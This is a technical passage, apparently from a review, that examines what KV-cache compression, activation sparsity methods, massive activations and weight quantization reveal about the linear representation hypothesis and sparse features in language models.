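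On LongBench, a set of tasks with long texts, BELT scored 23.3 points higher than the best rival method at the same 70% compression. If keys and values lay in a subspace with 30% as many dimensions, methods that minimize reconstruction error should have found it and lost almost nothing. The difference suggests that the discarded directions hold information, and that BELT keeps more of the information the model needs.

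Staniszewski and Łańcucki looked for redundancy between heads. The keys of two heads for the same token usually had a cosine similarity below 0.2, but rotating one head's keys to match the other's raised it substantially. One would expect this if different heads read many of the same features through different matrices. Their method, kvtc, fits one PCA basis to the keys of all heads and layers together and another to the values, and stores the strongest components with the most bits. Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a cache about a twentieth of its original size, and 56.8% with the full cache.

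Keys and values also share information. *LowRAM* (Delgado, Hazard and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network for each head to predict its values from its keys, and stored corrections only for the worst-predicted tokens. This cut the memory for values to a quarter of its original size, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 98% to 99% of its scores on two benchmarks. Either the key and value matrices read similar directions, or the residual stream varies along far fewer than 4,096 dimensions. Neither explanation requires sparse features. *LowRAM* refitted the network to each text, so part of the relationship may be specific to that text.

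### Sparse codes in Lexico

In *Lexico*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2024) stored keys and values as sparse sums of learned atoms. Each layer has one dictionary for keys and one for values, each with 1,024 or 4,096 atoms. They trained the dictionaries on keys and values from Wikipedia text, alternating, as in sparse coding, between finding codes of at most s atoms with OMP and adjusting the atoms by gradient descent.

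The model first processes the prompt with exact keys and values. OMP then replaces them with sparse codes, except for those of the most recent 128 tokens, which stay exact in a buffer. As the model generates new tokens, OMP encodes the keys and values of the oldest tokens in the buffer.

The model can compute attention without rebuilding the keys. A key with the code y1d1 + y2d2 + … has the following dot product with a query q:

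q·k = y1(q·d1) + y2(q·d2) + …

Lexico calculates q·dj once for every atom, and then needs only s multiplications per cached token instead of 128. With 4,096 atoms and s = 24, this takes fewer multiplications in total once the text is longer than about 5,000 tokens. The formula also divides each attention score into one contribution per atom. If the atoms were features, these contributions would show which features of an earlier token raised its score.

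Each code takes 3s + 2 bytes: one byte for each coefficient, two for each atom's index in the dictionary, and two more to mark where the code starts. An uncompressed vector takes 256 bytes. With s = 32, the code takes 98 bytes, or 38% of the original, and with s = 8 it takes 26 bytes, or 10%. About two thirds of each code's bytes store the atom indices.

According to Kim and colleagues, Lexico keeps 90–95% of the original performance on GSM8K with 15–25% of the memory. These are some of the scores behind that summary, with the buffer included in the memory:

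| Model | Full cache | 22–26% of the memory | 15.8% of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 49.9 | 48.8 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 79.6 | 75.1 | 51.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 48.6 | 44.4 | 39.2 |

The summary fits the middle column, where the models kept 91% to 98% of their scores, but in the last column they kept only 65% to 81%. Lexico still did better than rounding to 2 bits, which left Llama 3.1 with 67.9% at about a quarter of the memory. *CSR* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also matched the best rounding methods with sparse codes, using a neural network to generate the dictionary.

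These scores depend heavily on the exact copies of recent tokens. When the cache is compressed to 15.8% of its original memory, these copies take up roughly two thirds of what remains. In a test with 1,024 atoms and s = 16, Llama 3.1 scored 72.9% on GSM8K with the copies and 2.0% without them. So sparse codes of this size are adequate for older tokens but not for recent ones.

### Random atoms as a control

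Kim and colleagues also measured how well a dictionary with random atoms rebuilds the same vectors. This is the most informative part of the paper for the linear representation hypothesis. They used Llama 3.1 8B, 1,024 atoms and s = 32, and trained an SAE of the same size for comparison. The table gives the relative errors:

| Text | Dictionary trained with OMP | SAE | Random atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
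| Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| News articles | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Film reviews | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Tweets | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Relative error here is the length of the error vector divided by the length of the original vector, so it must be squared to compare it with an FVU. Squaring gives about 3% for the learned dictionary, 4% for the SAE and 7% for random atoms. Random atoms thus account for about 93% of a vector's squared length, and the learned dictionary accounts for only about four percentage points more.

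Random atoms do so well because each vector has only 128 dimensions and is rebuilt from 32 atoms. Any 32 directions chosen in advance would capture about 25% of the squared length of an average vector, and choosing the best 32 of 1,024 for each vector raises this to 93%. Random atoms are spread evenly over all directions, so they should rebuild pure noise about as well as they rebuild keys. That would explain why their error is 0.27 for every kind of text.

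Description length leads to a similar conclusion. Identifying 32 of 1,024 atoms takes about 202 bits if their order doesn't matter, and 32 coefficients of 8 bits take another 256, or 458 in total. By Shannon's formula, ideal coding with a 3% error needs at most ½ · 128 · log2(1/0.03), or about 324 bits, even for vectors with no structure. Ideal coding is impractical, and one could round Lexico's coefficients more coarsely. But most of the saving relative to the original vector's 2,048 bits comes from tolerating a small error, which is possible with any vectors.

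The evidence for learned structure is therefore that learned atoms leave 3% of the squared error, while random atoms leave 7%. The difference is real but modest. Each random atom removes on average about 8% of the squared error that remains, so around 40 random atoms would probably do as well as 32 learned ones.

Structure simpler than sparse features may explain some of that difference. Relative error is measured from zero, rather than from the mean as FVU is, so if all the keys in a layer share a large offset, a single atom along that offset lowers the relative error of every key. Kim and colleagues also found that keys from different texts form clusters, and an atom at the center of each cluster would help even if the keys were not sums of several features. To separate these explanations, researchers could train a dictionary on random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the keys,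 and then on random vectors with the same clusters.

The benchmark scores are weaker evidence than the reconstruction errors. In another experiment, OMP stopped adding atoms once the relative error fell below a threshold or it had used 32 atoms. With a threshold of 0.3, Llama 3.1's average score on LongBench was 48.9, compared with 50.3 for the full cache. Random atoms reach an error of 0.27, so they might preserve the score almost as well, although errors of the same size can lower the score by different amounts. Running the benchmarks with random atoms would be an easy way to check.

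### Whether one dictionary serves every text

If feature directions are fixed, as the hypothesis says, a new text should need a different selection of the dictionary's existing atoms, without any new ones being added. Kim and colleagues call their dictionaries universal because a model uses the same ones for every prompt. The table supports the hypothesis's prediction to some extent, since the error of a dictionary trained on Wikipedia rises only from 0.17 to at most 0.19 on other kinds of text.

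However, each dictionary is specific to one model and one layer, and the texts are all in English. Chen and colleagues found that effective rank varied little between English datasets but much more between languages. For the keys of Qwen3-4B, it was at least 42% of the maximum on every English dataset but 34% for Arabic, so text in other languages would be a harder test. Transfer is also not specific to sparse codes. kvtc uses the same PCA bases for every prompt, which only requires that keys from different texts have similar statistics.

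Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FAD-KV*, found that fixed dictionaries can fit poorly when a model reasons at length. They compared a fixed Lexico dictionary with one that gains a new atom whenever it rebuilds a vector too poorly. Their own method keeps the dictionary the same size by replacing an atom that no stored vector currently uses. The new atom is the part of the vector that the old atoms failed to explain. The table shows accuracy on LongReason, a test of reasoning over long texts:

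| Model | Fixed dictionary | Growing dictionary | Unused atoms replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26% | 44% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 64% | 65% |
| Qwen3 4B | 14% | 26% | 21% |

The results were less consistent on other tests. On RULER, which tests retrieval from long texts, Qwen3 4B averaged 70.9% at 8,000 tokens with the fixed dictionary, 78.4% with the growing one, and only 71.4% when the method replaced unused atoms. The growing dictionary uses more memory, so part of its advantage may come from its size.

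These gains are compatible with a universal set of directions. A dictionary with 4,096 atoms, trained only on Wikipedia, would probably miss features that are common in mathematical reasoning but rare in encyclopedia articles. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that a limited dictionary recovers the most common features first. The new atoms also may not be features. Each one is a leftover from a single vector, and it could help just because similar vectors recur later in the same text. A better test would be to train a much larger dictionary on varied text, including long reasoning, and check whether adding atoms still helps. If it did, a universal set of directions would look less plausible.

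Zhu and colleagues report two further measurements for Llama 3.2 3B on mathematics problems, with 4,096 atoms and s = 8. In the first, they ranked all the atoms by their dot product with the vector. The top 256 included 85.7% of the atoms that OMP would choose from the whole dictionary, so one dot product per atom narrows the search considerably. But 256 is 32 times the number of atoms needed, and about one in seven of OMP's choices is outside the top 256. OMP finds those atoms only after subtracting the contributions of others, as one would expect when atoms interfere.

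In the second measurement, 22.9% of the atoms were still unused after the model had read a representative prompt. The researchers treat these atoms as spare capacity, but the more striking result for the hypothesis is that a single prompt used the other 77%. If atoms represented specific properties, such as being about tennis, a mathematics problem should leave most of them unused. The atoms may instead be general-purpose building blocks. The method may also inflate the count of used atoms, because OMP here selects eight atoms for every vector even if the last few fit little more than noise.

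### Position rotates the keys

Most current language models, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, encode tokens' positions by rotating queries and keys, a method called rotary position encoding. It divides the 128 coordinates into 64 pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs rotate much faster than others. The dot product between a query and a key then depends on the distance between the two tokens, not on their absolute positions.

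Each rotation is a linear map, but it depends on the token's position, so a feature whose direction in the keys is Wa before the rotation has no fixed direction afterwards. As the position changes, each pair of coordinates moves around a circle. A dictionary of fixed atoms needs several atoms to cover these circles, as it does for the circle of weekdays.

Both kvtc and LowRAM undo the rotation before compressing keys, because the rotation hides some of the keys' low-rank structure. *ReCalKV* (2025) notes a drawback: the model must fully rebuild low-rank keys before it can apply the rotation again. Lexico's shortcut for computing attention avoids this rebuilding but needs rotated keys. With unrotated keys, the products q·dj would change with the distance between tokens, so the model couldn't calculate them just once.

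A Lexico atom for keys may thus represent a mixture of content and position, which makes it a poor candidate for a feature. For the same reason, Lexico's errors may understate how sparse keys are. If features have fixed directions before the rotation, a dictionary trained on unrotated keys should beat random atoms by a wider margin. Values would be a useful comparison, because models don't rotate them.

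### Errors the model can tolerate

Small reconstruction errors guarantee that a head's output changes little. Zhu and colleagues proved that if every rebuilt key is within Ek of the original and every rebuilt value within Ev, the output changes by at most

2·V·Q·Ek/√128 + Ev

for heads with 128 coordinates, where Q is the greatest length of a query and V the greatest length of a rebuilt value. Errors in keys and values have different effects. An error in a value changes only what the head copies from that token, while an error in a key can direct attention to the wrong token.

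A large error can be harmless, so the guarantee doesn't hold in reverse. Delgado and colleagues compared several ways of predicting keys and values, all at a third of the original memory, and found that reconstruction error was only weakly related to benchmark scores. Zhu and colleagues' method allows errors of up to 0.7 in values before it replaces an atom. An error of 0.7 means that 49% of the value's squared length is missing.

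A model can keep its accuracy even if compression has removed many features. Losing a feature lowers a benchmark score only if the questions depend on that feature and the model can't get the same information from another token, head or layer. When kvtc made its cache at least 60 times smaller, Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.2% on GSM8K and 60.7% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above its scores with the full cache. But kvtc normally leaves the first four tokens and the most recent 128 uncompressed, and compressing either group at a similar ratio could greatly reduce accuracy on some tests.

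Researchers could check directly by training linear probes on the original keys and values and applying them to the reconstructions. They could also examine what activates the atoms, which Kim and colleagues judge only by reconstruction error and benchmark scores. Lexico makes it fairly easy to test an atom's effect, because each atom adds a separate term to the attention score. Researchers could delete one atom's term and see whether the model stops attending to tokens with a particular property. If many atoms had such specific effects, and the same atoms reappeared when researchers retrained the dictionary, that would be much stronger evidence for feature directions than the cache's compressibility is.

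## Dropping small coordinates and spreading out large ones

Dictionaries and principal components describe an activation vector using directions learned from data. Engineers also make models more efficient by working on the vector's d coordinates one at a time, either setting the small ones to zero or reducing the few that are enormous. The linear representation hypothesis gives the coordinate axes no special role, so the evidence these methods provide about the hypothesis depends on whether the axes mean anything.

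### Skipping small coordinates

When a layer multiplies an activation vector by a weight matrix, it multiplies each column of the matrix by the matching coordinate of the vector and adds up the results. If a coordinate is zero, the processor doesn't need to load the matching column. Skipping columns makes the model faster because loading weights from memory takes most of the time when a model generates text for one user at a time.

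Older models with ReLU neurons naturally produce many zeros. In *Activation Sparsity Opportunities for Compressing General Large Language Models*, Dhar, Deng and colleagues (2024) found that more than 92% of the feed-forward activations were zero in every layer of OPT-6.7B, a ReLU model. Most newer models use smoother activation functions, and the paper reports no natural zeros in Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B.

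Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, showed how to create zeros in such models without retraining them. Their method, TEAL, has three steps:

1. Run the model on ordinary text and record the sizes of the coordinates that enter each weight matrix.
2. Choose a sparsity, such as 50%, and find the threshold that half of the coordinates fall below.
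3. From then on, set every coordinate below the threshold to zero and skip the matching column.

TEAL also divides the sparsity unevenly among the seven matrices of each layer. At each step, it raises the sparsity of the matrix where doing so changes the layer's output least.

With 40% of coordinates set to zero, Llama 3 8B's average score on six benchmarks fell from 68.1 to 66.2, and with 50% it fell to 63.4. Llama 3 70B lost less, falling from 80.4 to 79.3 with 40% set to zero and to 78.3 with 50%. Scores on some benchmarks fell further than the average. With 50% set to zero, the smaller model's accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell from 49.8% to 38.1%.

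On an A6000 graphics card, text generation became up to 1.53 times as fast at 40% sparsity and up to 1.8 times as fast at 50%. On the A100, which has faster memory, it became at most 1.45 times as fast at 50%. The savings also shrink when a model processes several texts at once, because each text needs different columns. In one layer of Llama 2 7B, the model could skip about 60% of a matrix's columns for one text, but only about 38% for four texts at the same error.

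### What a structureless vector would lose

One might conclude that half of each activation vector is unused, as if only a few coordinates carried features. But a vector without any structure passes nearly the same test. Suppose every coordinate is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1. If we zero the fraction p of coordinates with the smallest sizes, we lose this share of the squared length:

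p − 2t·φ(t)

Here t is the threshold and φ(t) = 0.399·exp(−t²/2) is the height of the bell curve at t. For p = 0.5, the threshold is 0.674 and φ(t) is 0.318, so the loss is 0.5 − 0.429 = 0.071, or about 7%. The smaller half of the numbers contributes little to the sum because squaring makes them even smaller.

Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues derived the error formula behind this calculation. They also found that the vectors entering the attention modules and feed-forward blocks of Llama 3 8B have roughly Gaussian coordinates. Inside the modules, the distribution has a sharper peak and longer tails, closer to a Laplace distribution. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, give the formula for that case. The share of squared length that survives is

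(1 − p)(a² + 2a + 2)/2, where a = −ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.5 this is 0.967, so zeroing half the coordinates loses about 3%. The evidence for structure is therefore the difference between 7% and 3%, which is much less impressive than the number of zeros.

Even that difference may not come from features. Most current models have gated feed-forward blocks, in which two matrices turn the input into two longer vectors, called "up" and "gate". The block applies an activation function to the gate vector and multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The product is called the intermediate vector, and its coordinates are the neurons. A third matrix maps them back to the residual stream. If we multiply two independent Gaussian numbers for each neuron, zeroing the half of the products with the smallest magnitudes loses only about 1.6% of the squared length, so gating can produce long tails even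 from inputs with no structure.

Conversely, a vector that fits the hypothesis perfectly can look structureless if we examine one coordinate at a time. In the earlier example, 50 of a million features are active with value 1, and each feature has a random direction in 4,096 dimensions whose coordinates are each +1/64 or −1/64. Every coordinate of the activation vector is a sum of 50 random signs divided by 64, so its distribution is close to Gaussian. About eight in nine coordinates are nonzero, even though very few features are active.

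Zeroing the smallest half of this vector's coordinates still does little harm. It removes about 7% of the squared length, so a probe along an active feature's direction gives about 0.93 instead of 1. It also adds a random error of about 0.03, much less than the 0.11 of interference from the other features. We would therefore expect TEAL to succeed even if every feature were spread over every coordinate.

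### Differences between models and layers

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured how many coordinates different models can do without. For each activation vector, they kept the largest coordinates until their absolute values added up to a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero. They define critical sparsity as the highest share of zeros at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. These are averages over nine tasks, for models before instruction tuning:

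| Model | Input to feed-forward block | Gate vector | Intermediate vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 29% | 23% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35% | 29% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43% | 42% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51% | 53% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28% | 27% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 28% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48% | 37% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 54% | 40% | 66% |

Larger models generally tolerate more zeros, although Qwen 2.5 3B reached 71% sparsity on the intermediate vector, more than the 32B model. The trend is partly due to larger models tolerating more error, since they kept their accuracy with a smaller share of the total absolute value. Critical sparsity also varied considerably between tasks, so a threshold that is safe for one task may not be safe for another.

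The intermediate vector tolerates the most zeros in every row. This is consistent with neurons being meaningful units, but the arithmetic of gating could also explain it. Comparing the squared length lost in trained networks and random-weight networks would help distinguish these explanations.

Prox relies on the intermediate vector's tolerance for dropping small coordinates. Liu, Chen and colleagues first computed all the neurons and then dropped the smallest 70%, which raised perplexity by less than 3% in most of their models. This saves no time, because the model has already computed the neurons it drops. Prox therefore estimates the neurons' sizes first, using the larger input coordinates and a rough 4-bit copy of the weights. It then uses the original weights to compute only the neurons that look large. In a test on Qwen3 8B, the estimate and the exact values agreed on about 82% of the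 neurons to keep.

The table shows average scores on six benchmarks. The percentages are the reduction in feed-forward computation, after counting the cost of the estimate:

| Model | Unchanged | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 61.4 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.1 | 68.8 | 66.4 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.1 | 74.6 | 73.3 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 77.9 | 76.6 | 76.1 | 74.8 |
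| Gemma 3 12B | 77.9 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 74.8 |

The 50% and 60% settings both drop 70% of the neurons and differ only in how carefully Prox chooses them. The 70% setting drops about 77%. It made generation up to 1.99 times as fast on an A6000, and between 1.2 and 1.6 times as fast on an A100. At this setting, Prox scored 68.6 on Qwen3 8B and TEAL scored 63.3. TEAL passes its approximate neuron values to the next matrix, while Prox uses approximate values only to decide which neurons to compute.

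### Why the residual stream can be rotated

The activation function fixes the axes inside a feed-forward block. For example, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating the neurons therefore changes the model.

The residual stream is different, and *La RoSA* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Most current models apply RMSNorm to the stream before each module receives it. RMSNorm divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by a constant. (It also has a learned scale for each coordinate, but one can multiply these scales into the next weight matrix.) Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so rotating before RMSNorm gives the same result as rotating after it.

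One can therefore choose any rotation Q and replace every vector h in the stream with Qh. To compensate, one multiplies each matrix that reads from the stream, including the final output matrix, by the inverse of Q, and each matrix that writes to the stream by Q. One also rotates the tokens' starting vectors by Q. Every module then receives the same information as before, so the model's output is identical apart from rounding errors.

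Like the key matrix in attention, the rotation keeps the feature values and only replaces each direction ai with Qai. It also preserves the angles between directions, so a dictionary whose atoms rotate with the stream needs the same number of atoms. But the number of zero coordinates can change. For example, the vector (1, 0) has one zero coordinate before a 45-degree rotation and none after it.

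*La RoSA* uses this freedom to find axes that suit zeroing. Its method, LaRoSA, rotates the stream so that its axes are the principal components at each layer, and then keeps the largest coordinates. A small extra matrix between layers converts one layer's rotation into the next. With half the coordinates at zero, these were the perplexities for Llama 3 8B:

| Axes used for the stream | Perplexity |
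|---|---|
| Original model, nothing set to zero | 6.13 |
| Original axes | 7.71 |
| One rotation shared by all layers | 7.76 |
| A separate rotation for each layer | 7.22 |

The shared rotation raised perplexity by only 0.05, and the separate rotations lowered it by 0.49. If the original axes had been the model's features, rotating away from them should have raised it a lot. A random rotation would have been a cleaner test, because the shared one came from the average of all the layers' covariances. Still, the result gives little reason to think that individual coordinates of the stream are features.

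Unequal variances alone can make some axes better than others for dropping small coordinates, so the lower perplexity with principal components isn't evidence of sparse features either. For example, a vector could be purely Gaussian but have nine times as much variance in half of its directions as in the other half. If the axes follow those directions, zeroing the smaller half of the coordinates loses about 3.5% of the squared length. If a rotation mixes the directions evenly, the loss is 7.1%.

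### Outlier features and massive activations

The largest coordinates became a problem when engineers tried to store activations as 8-bit numbers. In 2022 Tim Dettmers and colleagues found that 8-bit storage worked for small language models but failed for those with about 6.7 billion parameters or more. In the larger models, a few coordinates, the same ones in most layers, had values up to 20 times larger than the others. A rounding scale wide enough for these "outlier features" was too coarse for the rest, so the researchers kept the outliers in 16 bits and rounded everything else to 8.

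In 2024 Mingjie Sun and colleagues described massive activations, which are more extreme than outlier features. They occur at only a few token positions, mostly the first token and delimiters such as periods, while outlier features are large for many tokens. Massive activations can be several orders of magnitude larger than ordinary values, and they hardly depend on the text. As described earlier, Delisle and Tan found that massive activations make sparse autoencoders look more accurate than they are.

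Sun and colleagues connected massive activations to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so when no token has useful information for the head, a sink provides a default place for the weight.

Later in 2024, QuaRot spread out large coordinates by multiplying the stream by a random Hadamard matrix, a rotation whose entries all have the same size. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, the entries are +1/64 and −1/64. The rotation turns a vector with one coordinate of 1,000 and zeros elsewhere into one whose coordinates are all +15.6 or −15.6. The vector keeps its length but is much easier to round, because no coordinate is larger than the others.

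QuaRot uses a rotation that spreads a vector evenly over its coordinates, while LaRoSA uses one that concentrates it in a few. Both preserve the original model's output until they round or zero values, so whether the stream looks concentrated or spread out depends on the axes used to describe it.

### Where massive activations come from

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add the huge values to the stream, which carries them through the middle of the network. One or a few late blocks then cancel them by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign.

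In the models they studied, the source is usually a gated feed-forward block. For the affected tokens in Llama 2 7B, the block's activation function changes its input very little, and the up and gate matrices take nearly the same reading of the input. Multiplying the two readings then amounts to squaring one of them. For an affected coordinate k, the block's output is approximately

λk·(s·h)²

Here h is the block's normalized input, s is a fixed direction, and λk is a large constant for that coordinate. The output is very large when h points along s, but it is negligible for most tokens.

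All the affected coordinates share nearly the same s, so they become large together and in fixed proportions. The block therefore adds a number, (s·h)², times a fixed vector, (λ1, λ2, …). This is a feature value times a feature direction, like each term of the sum in the linear representation hypothesis, even though the computation that produces it is quadratic.

In all seven models tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, but rarely did so in later positions. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it attends only to itself, and the attention module applies the same linear map to it in every text. This map turns the token's vector toward s. Something similar happens to delimiters because they attend mostly to themselves in many heads in the early layers.

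Normalization then turns these tokens into sinks. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, two with values of 1,000 and 500 and the rest about 1. Its length is about 1,120. RMSNorm rescales it to a length of 64, which shrinks the ordinary coordinates to about 0.06, so they hold only about 0.3% of the squared length. Since the large coordinates always have the same proportions, the next module receives nearly identical inputs for all such tokens, and their keys are nearly the same. A head can learn to direct its queries toward that key as a default.

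This may also explain why TEAL does the most damage when it zeroes coordinates of the first tokens. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that these tokens need much lower thresholds than later ones. If normalization has shrunk almost all of the first tokens' coordinates, a threshold set on ordinary tokens will zero far more than half of them.

To find out whether models need massive activations, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters from scratch. These results are for different kinds of normalization, where the sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are:

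| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A bounded function on each coordinate instead | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The models did at least as well without the enormous values, and they still had attention sinks. Enormous values can also form without gated feed-forward blocks, since a version with purely linear ones built them up over several layers, reaching 688. Turning off weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, raised the largest activation to 12,275 without improving perplexity. The size of these values is therefore a poor guide to how much information they carry.

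Papers differ on how massive activations arise. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that they appear abruptly in one layer and keep a stable direction afterwards, and it links them to that layer's normalization and weights. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) instead identifies a single coordinate that acts as a switch. When its value passes a threshold, the feed-forward block's output takes the shape of particular weight columns, which already have the pattern of massive activations. The paper adds that an assumption behind an earlier explanation holds for only a few models.

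### Why some coordinates stand out

If the residual stream can be rotated freely, it is surprising that large values gather in a few coordinates instead of lying along an arbitrary direction, spread across many coordinates. Interpretability researchers call a set of axes privileged if something about the network makes features or other structure likely to line up with them. Neurons are privileged, but nothing in the stream's design favors its coordinates.

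Nelson Elhage, Robert Lasenby and Chris Olah of Anthropic investigated this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023). They ruled out normalization and limited numerical precision, and concluded that the cause was probably Adam, the algorithm that most developers use to train language models. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, based on the size of its recent gradients. Since each weight belongs to a particular coordinate, training with Adam treats the axes differently from other directions, even though the finished network's computation doesn't require it.

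This is compatible with the newer account, in which normalization is central. Normalization can explain why a model benefits from a very large component in some fixed direction, and the optimizer can explain why that direction lies along a few axes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested different settings of AdamW, a variant of Adam, but a comparison with an optimizer that treats all directions alike would test the combined explanation better.

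A privileged coordinate isn't necessarily interpretable. The coordinates with massive activations stand out, but they mainly indicate that a token comes first or is a delimiter. Researchers therefore have good reason to look for learned directions in the residual stream instead of reading individual coordinates. Neurons are a more natural place to look for features, but superposition lets a network spread many features over the same neurons, so a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things.

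### Models trained to be sparse

Some researchers have tried to prevent this by training networks whose units are easier to interpret. An early attempt, *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), by Elhage and others at Anthropic, used an activation function that lets large activations suppress small ones. The share of neurons that people could readily interpret rose from about 35% to 60%, with little effect on performance. However, the researchers found signs that the change had also hidden some features. The model needed an extra normalization step to perform well, and that step could amplify small activations and so let features pass through them. A unit's large values can therefore be easy to interpret while its small values carry other features, which is a reason not to treat small coordinates as noise.

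Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI went further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections, and also limited how many activations could be nonzero. For simple tasks, they could isolate small circuits whose parts often corresponded to natural concepts. Making the weights sparser improved interpretability but reduced capability, and making the model larger improved this trade-off. These models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

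Sparsity is much easier to achieve when speed is the only goal. Developers moved away from ReLU because gated blocks performed better, and restoring ReLU in a finished model can take further training on hundreds of billions of tokens. Training for sparsity from the start seems to avoid most of these problems. Chong You and colleagues at Google (2025) reported competitive benchmark results for a model that used only 8% of its feed-forward neurons for each token. Szatkowski and colleagues note that Google's Gemma 3n models include layers designed for activation sparsity.

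Networks with few active neurons have thus become more practical, but a neuron that is rarely active can still respond to several unrelated things. As of 2025, Gao and colleagues' more interpretable models still required a great deal of compute. Even if they required little, they would not show how ordinary models store features. If a network gives a concept its own neuron because training restricted the alternatives, that shows such a code can work, but an unrestricted network may store the same concept along a direction that involves thousands of neurons.

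## What rounding does to features

If a feature lies along a direction that spreads over thousands of coordinates, a small error in each coordinate should barely change the feature's measured value. Quantization rounds numbers to a coarse grid, which introduces errors of roughly known size, so researchers can use it to test which features can still be read accurately. They can round the activations directly or round the weights, which makes every layer compute slightly wrong activations and pass them on.

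### The error along one direction

The simplest scheme stores each number as a whole number times a scale factor s, also called the step size. With n bits, the whole numbers run from −(2^(n−1) − 1) to 2^(n−1) − 1, which is −7 to 7 for 4 bits and −127 to 127 for 8 bits. The scale factor is usually the largest absolute value in a group of numbers, divided by the top of that range. If the largest coordinate of a vector is 3.5, then s is 0.5 with 4 bits, and a coordinate of 1.2 rounds to 2 steps, or 1.0.

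Each rounding error e lies between −s/2 and s/2. If every value in that range is equally likely, its variance is s²/12. A probe b of length 1 picks up the error b1e1 + b2e2 + … + bded, and if the errors are independent, the variance of this sum is

(b1² + b2² + … + bd²) · s²/12 = s²/12

The standard deviation of the error along the probe's direction is therefore s/√12, or about 0.29s, regardless of the number of dimensions. The whole error vector is about √d times as long, but almost all of it is perpendicular to the probe's direction.

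In the earlier example with 50 of a million features active, the 4,096 coordinates have a typical size of 0.11, and the largest is about 0.42. Rounding them to 4 bits gives a step of 0.06 and adds an error of about 0.017 to each reading. Interference from the other features is more than six times as large.

The calculation assumes that rounding errors average zero and are uncorrelated across coordinates, which *KBBQ* (2026) lists among the standard assumptions about quantization noise. A single outlier can violate these assumptions. Suppose one coordinate is 3.1, or 28 times the typical size. The rounding step grows to 0.44, so every coordinate smaller than 0.22 in magnitude, about 95% of them, rounds to zero. The error in each of these coordinates is minus its value, so together the errors point against the activation vector. A probe along an active feature's direction would then give roughly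 0.4 instead of 1.

### Rounding the weights

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, used a fixed SAE to measure what happens to features when a model's weights lose precision. The method has four steps:

1. Run the original model on a set of texts and record how strongly each SAE feature is active on every token.
2. Round the weights of the attention modules and feed-forward blocks, with a separate scale factor for each output.
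3. Run the rounded model on the same tokens and pass its activations through the same SAE.
4. Calculate the correlation between each feature's two sets of values.

A feature survives if its correlation is above 0.9, is degraded between 0.5 and 0.9, and is damaged below 0.5. Only features active on more than 0.1% of tokens count. If rounding adds independent noise to a feature's value, a correlation of 0.9 means the noise's standard deviation is about half the feature's, and a correlation of 0.5 means it is 1.7 times the feature's.

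The table compares survival with the change in perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the actual next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens.

| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M, perplexity | Pythia-70M, features surviving | Gemma 2 2B, perplexity | Gemma 2 2B, features surviving |
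|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +71% | 38.0% | +18% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +371% | 14.5% | +46% | 12.4% |

With 7-bit weights, Gemma's perplexity improved while 18.7% of its active features degraded. With 6-bit weights, only 51.3% survived, and perplexity rose by 4.0% or fell by 3.5% depending on how much preceding text the model was given. None of Gemma's features fell below a correlation of 0.5 at 6 bits, so rounding degraded features without destroying them.

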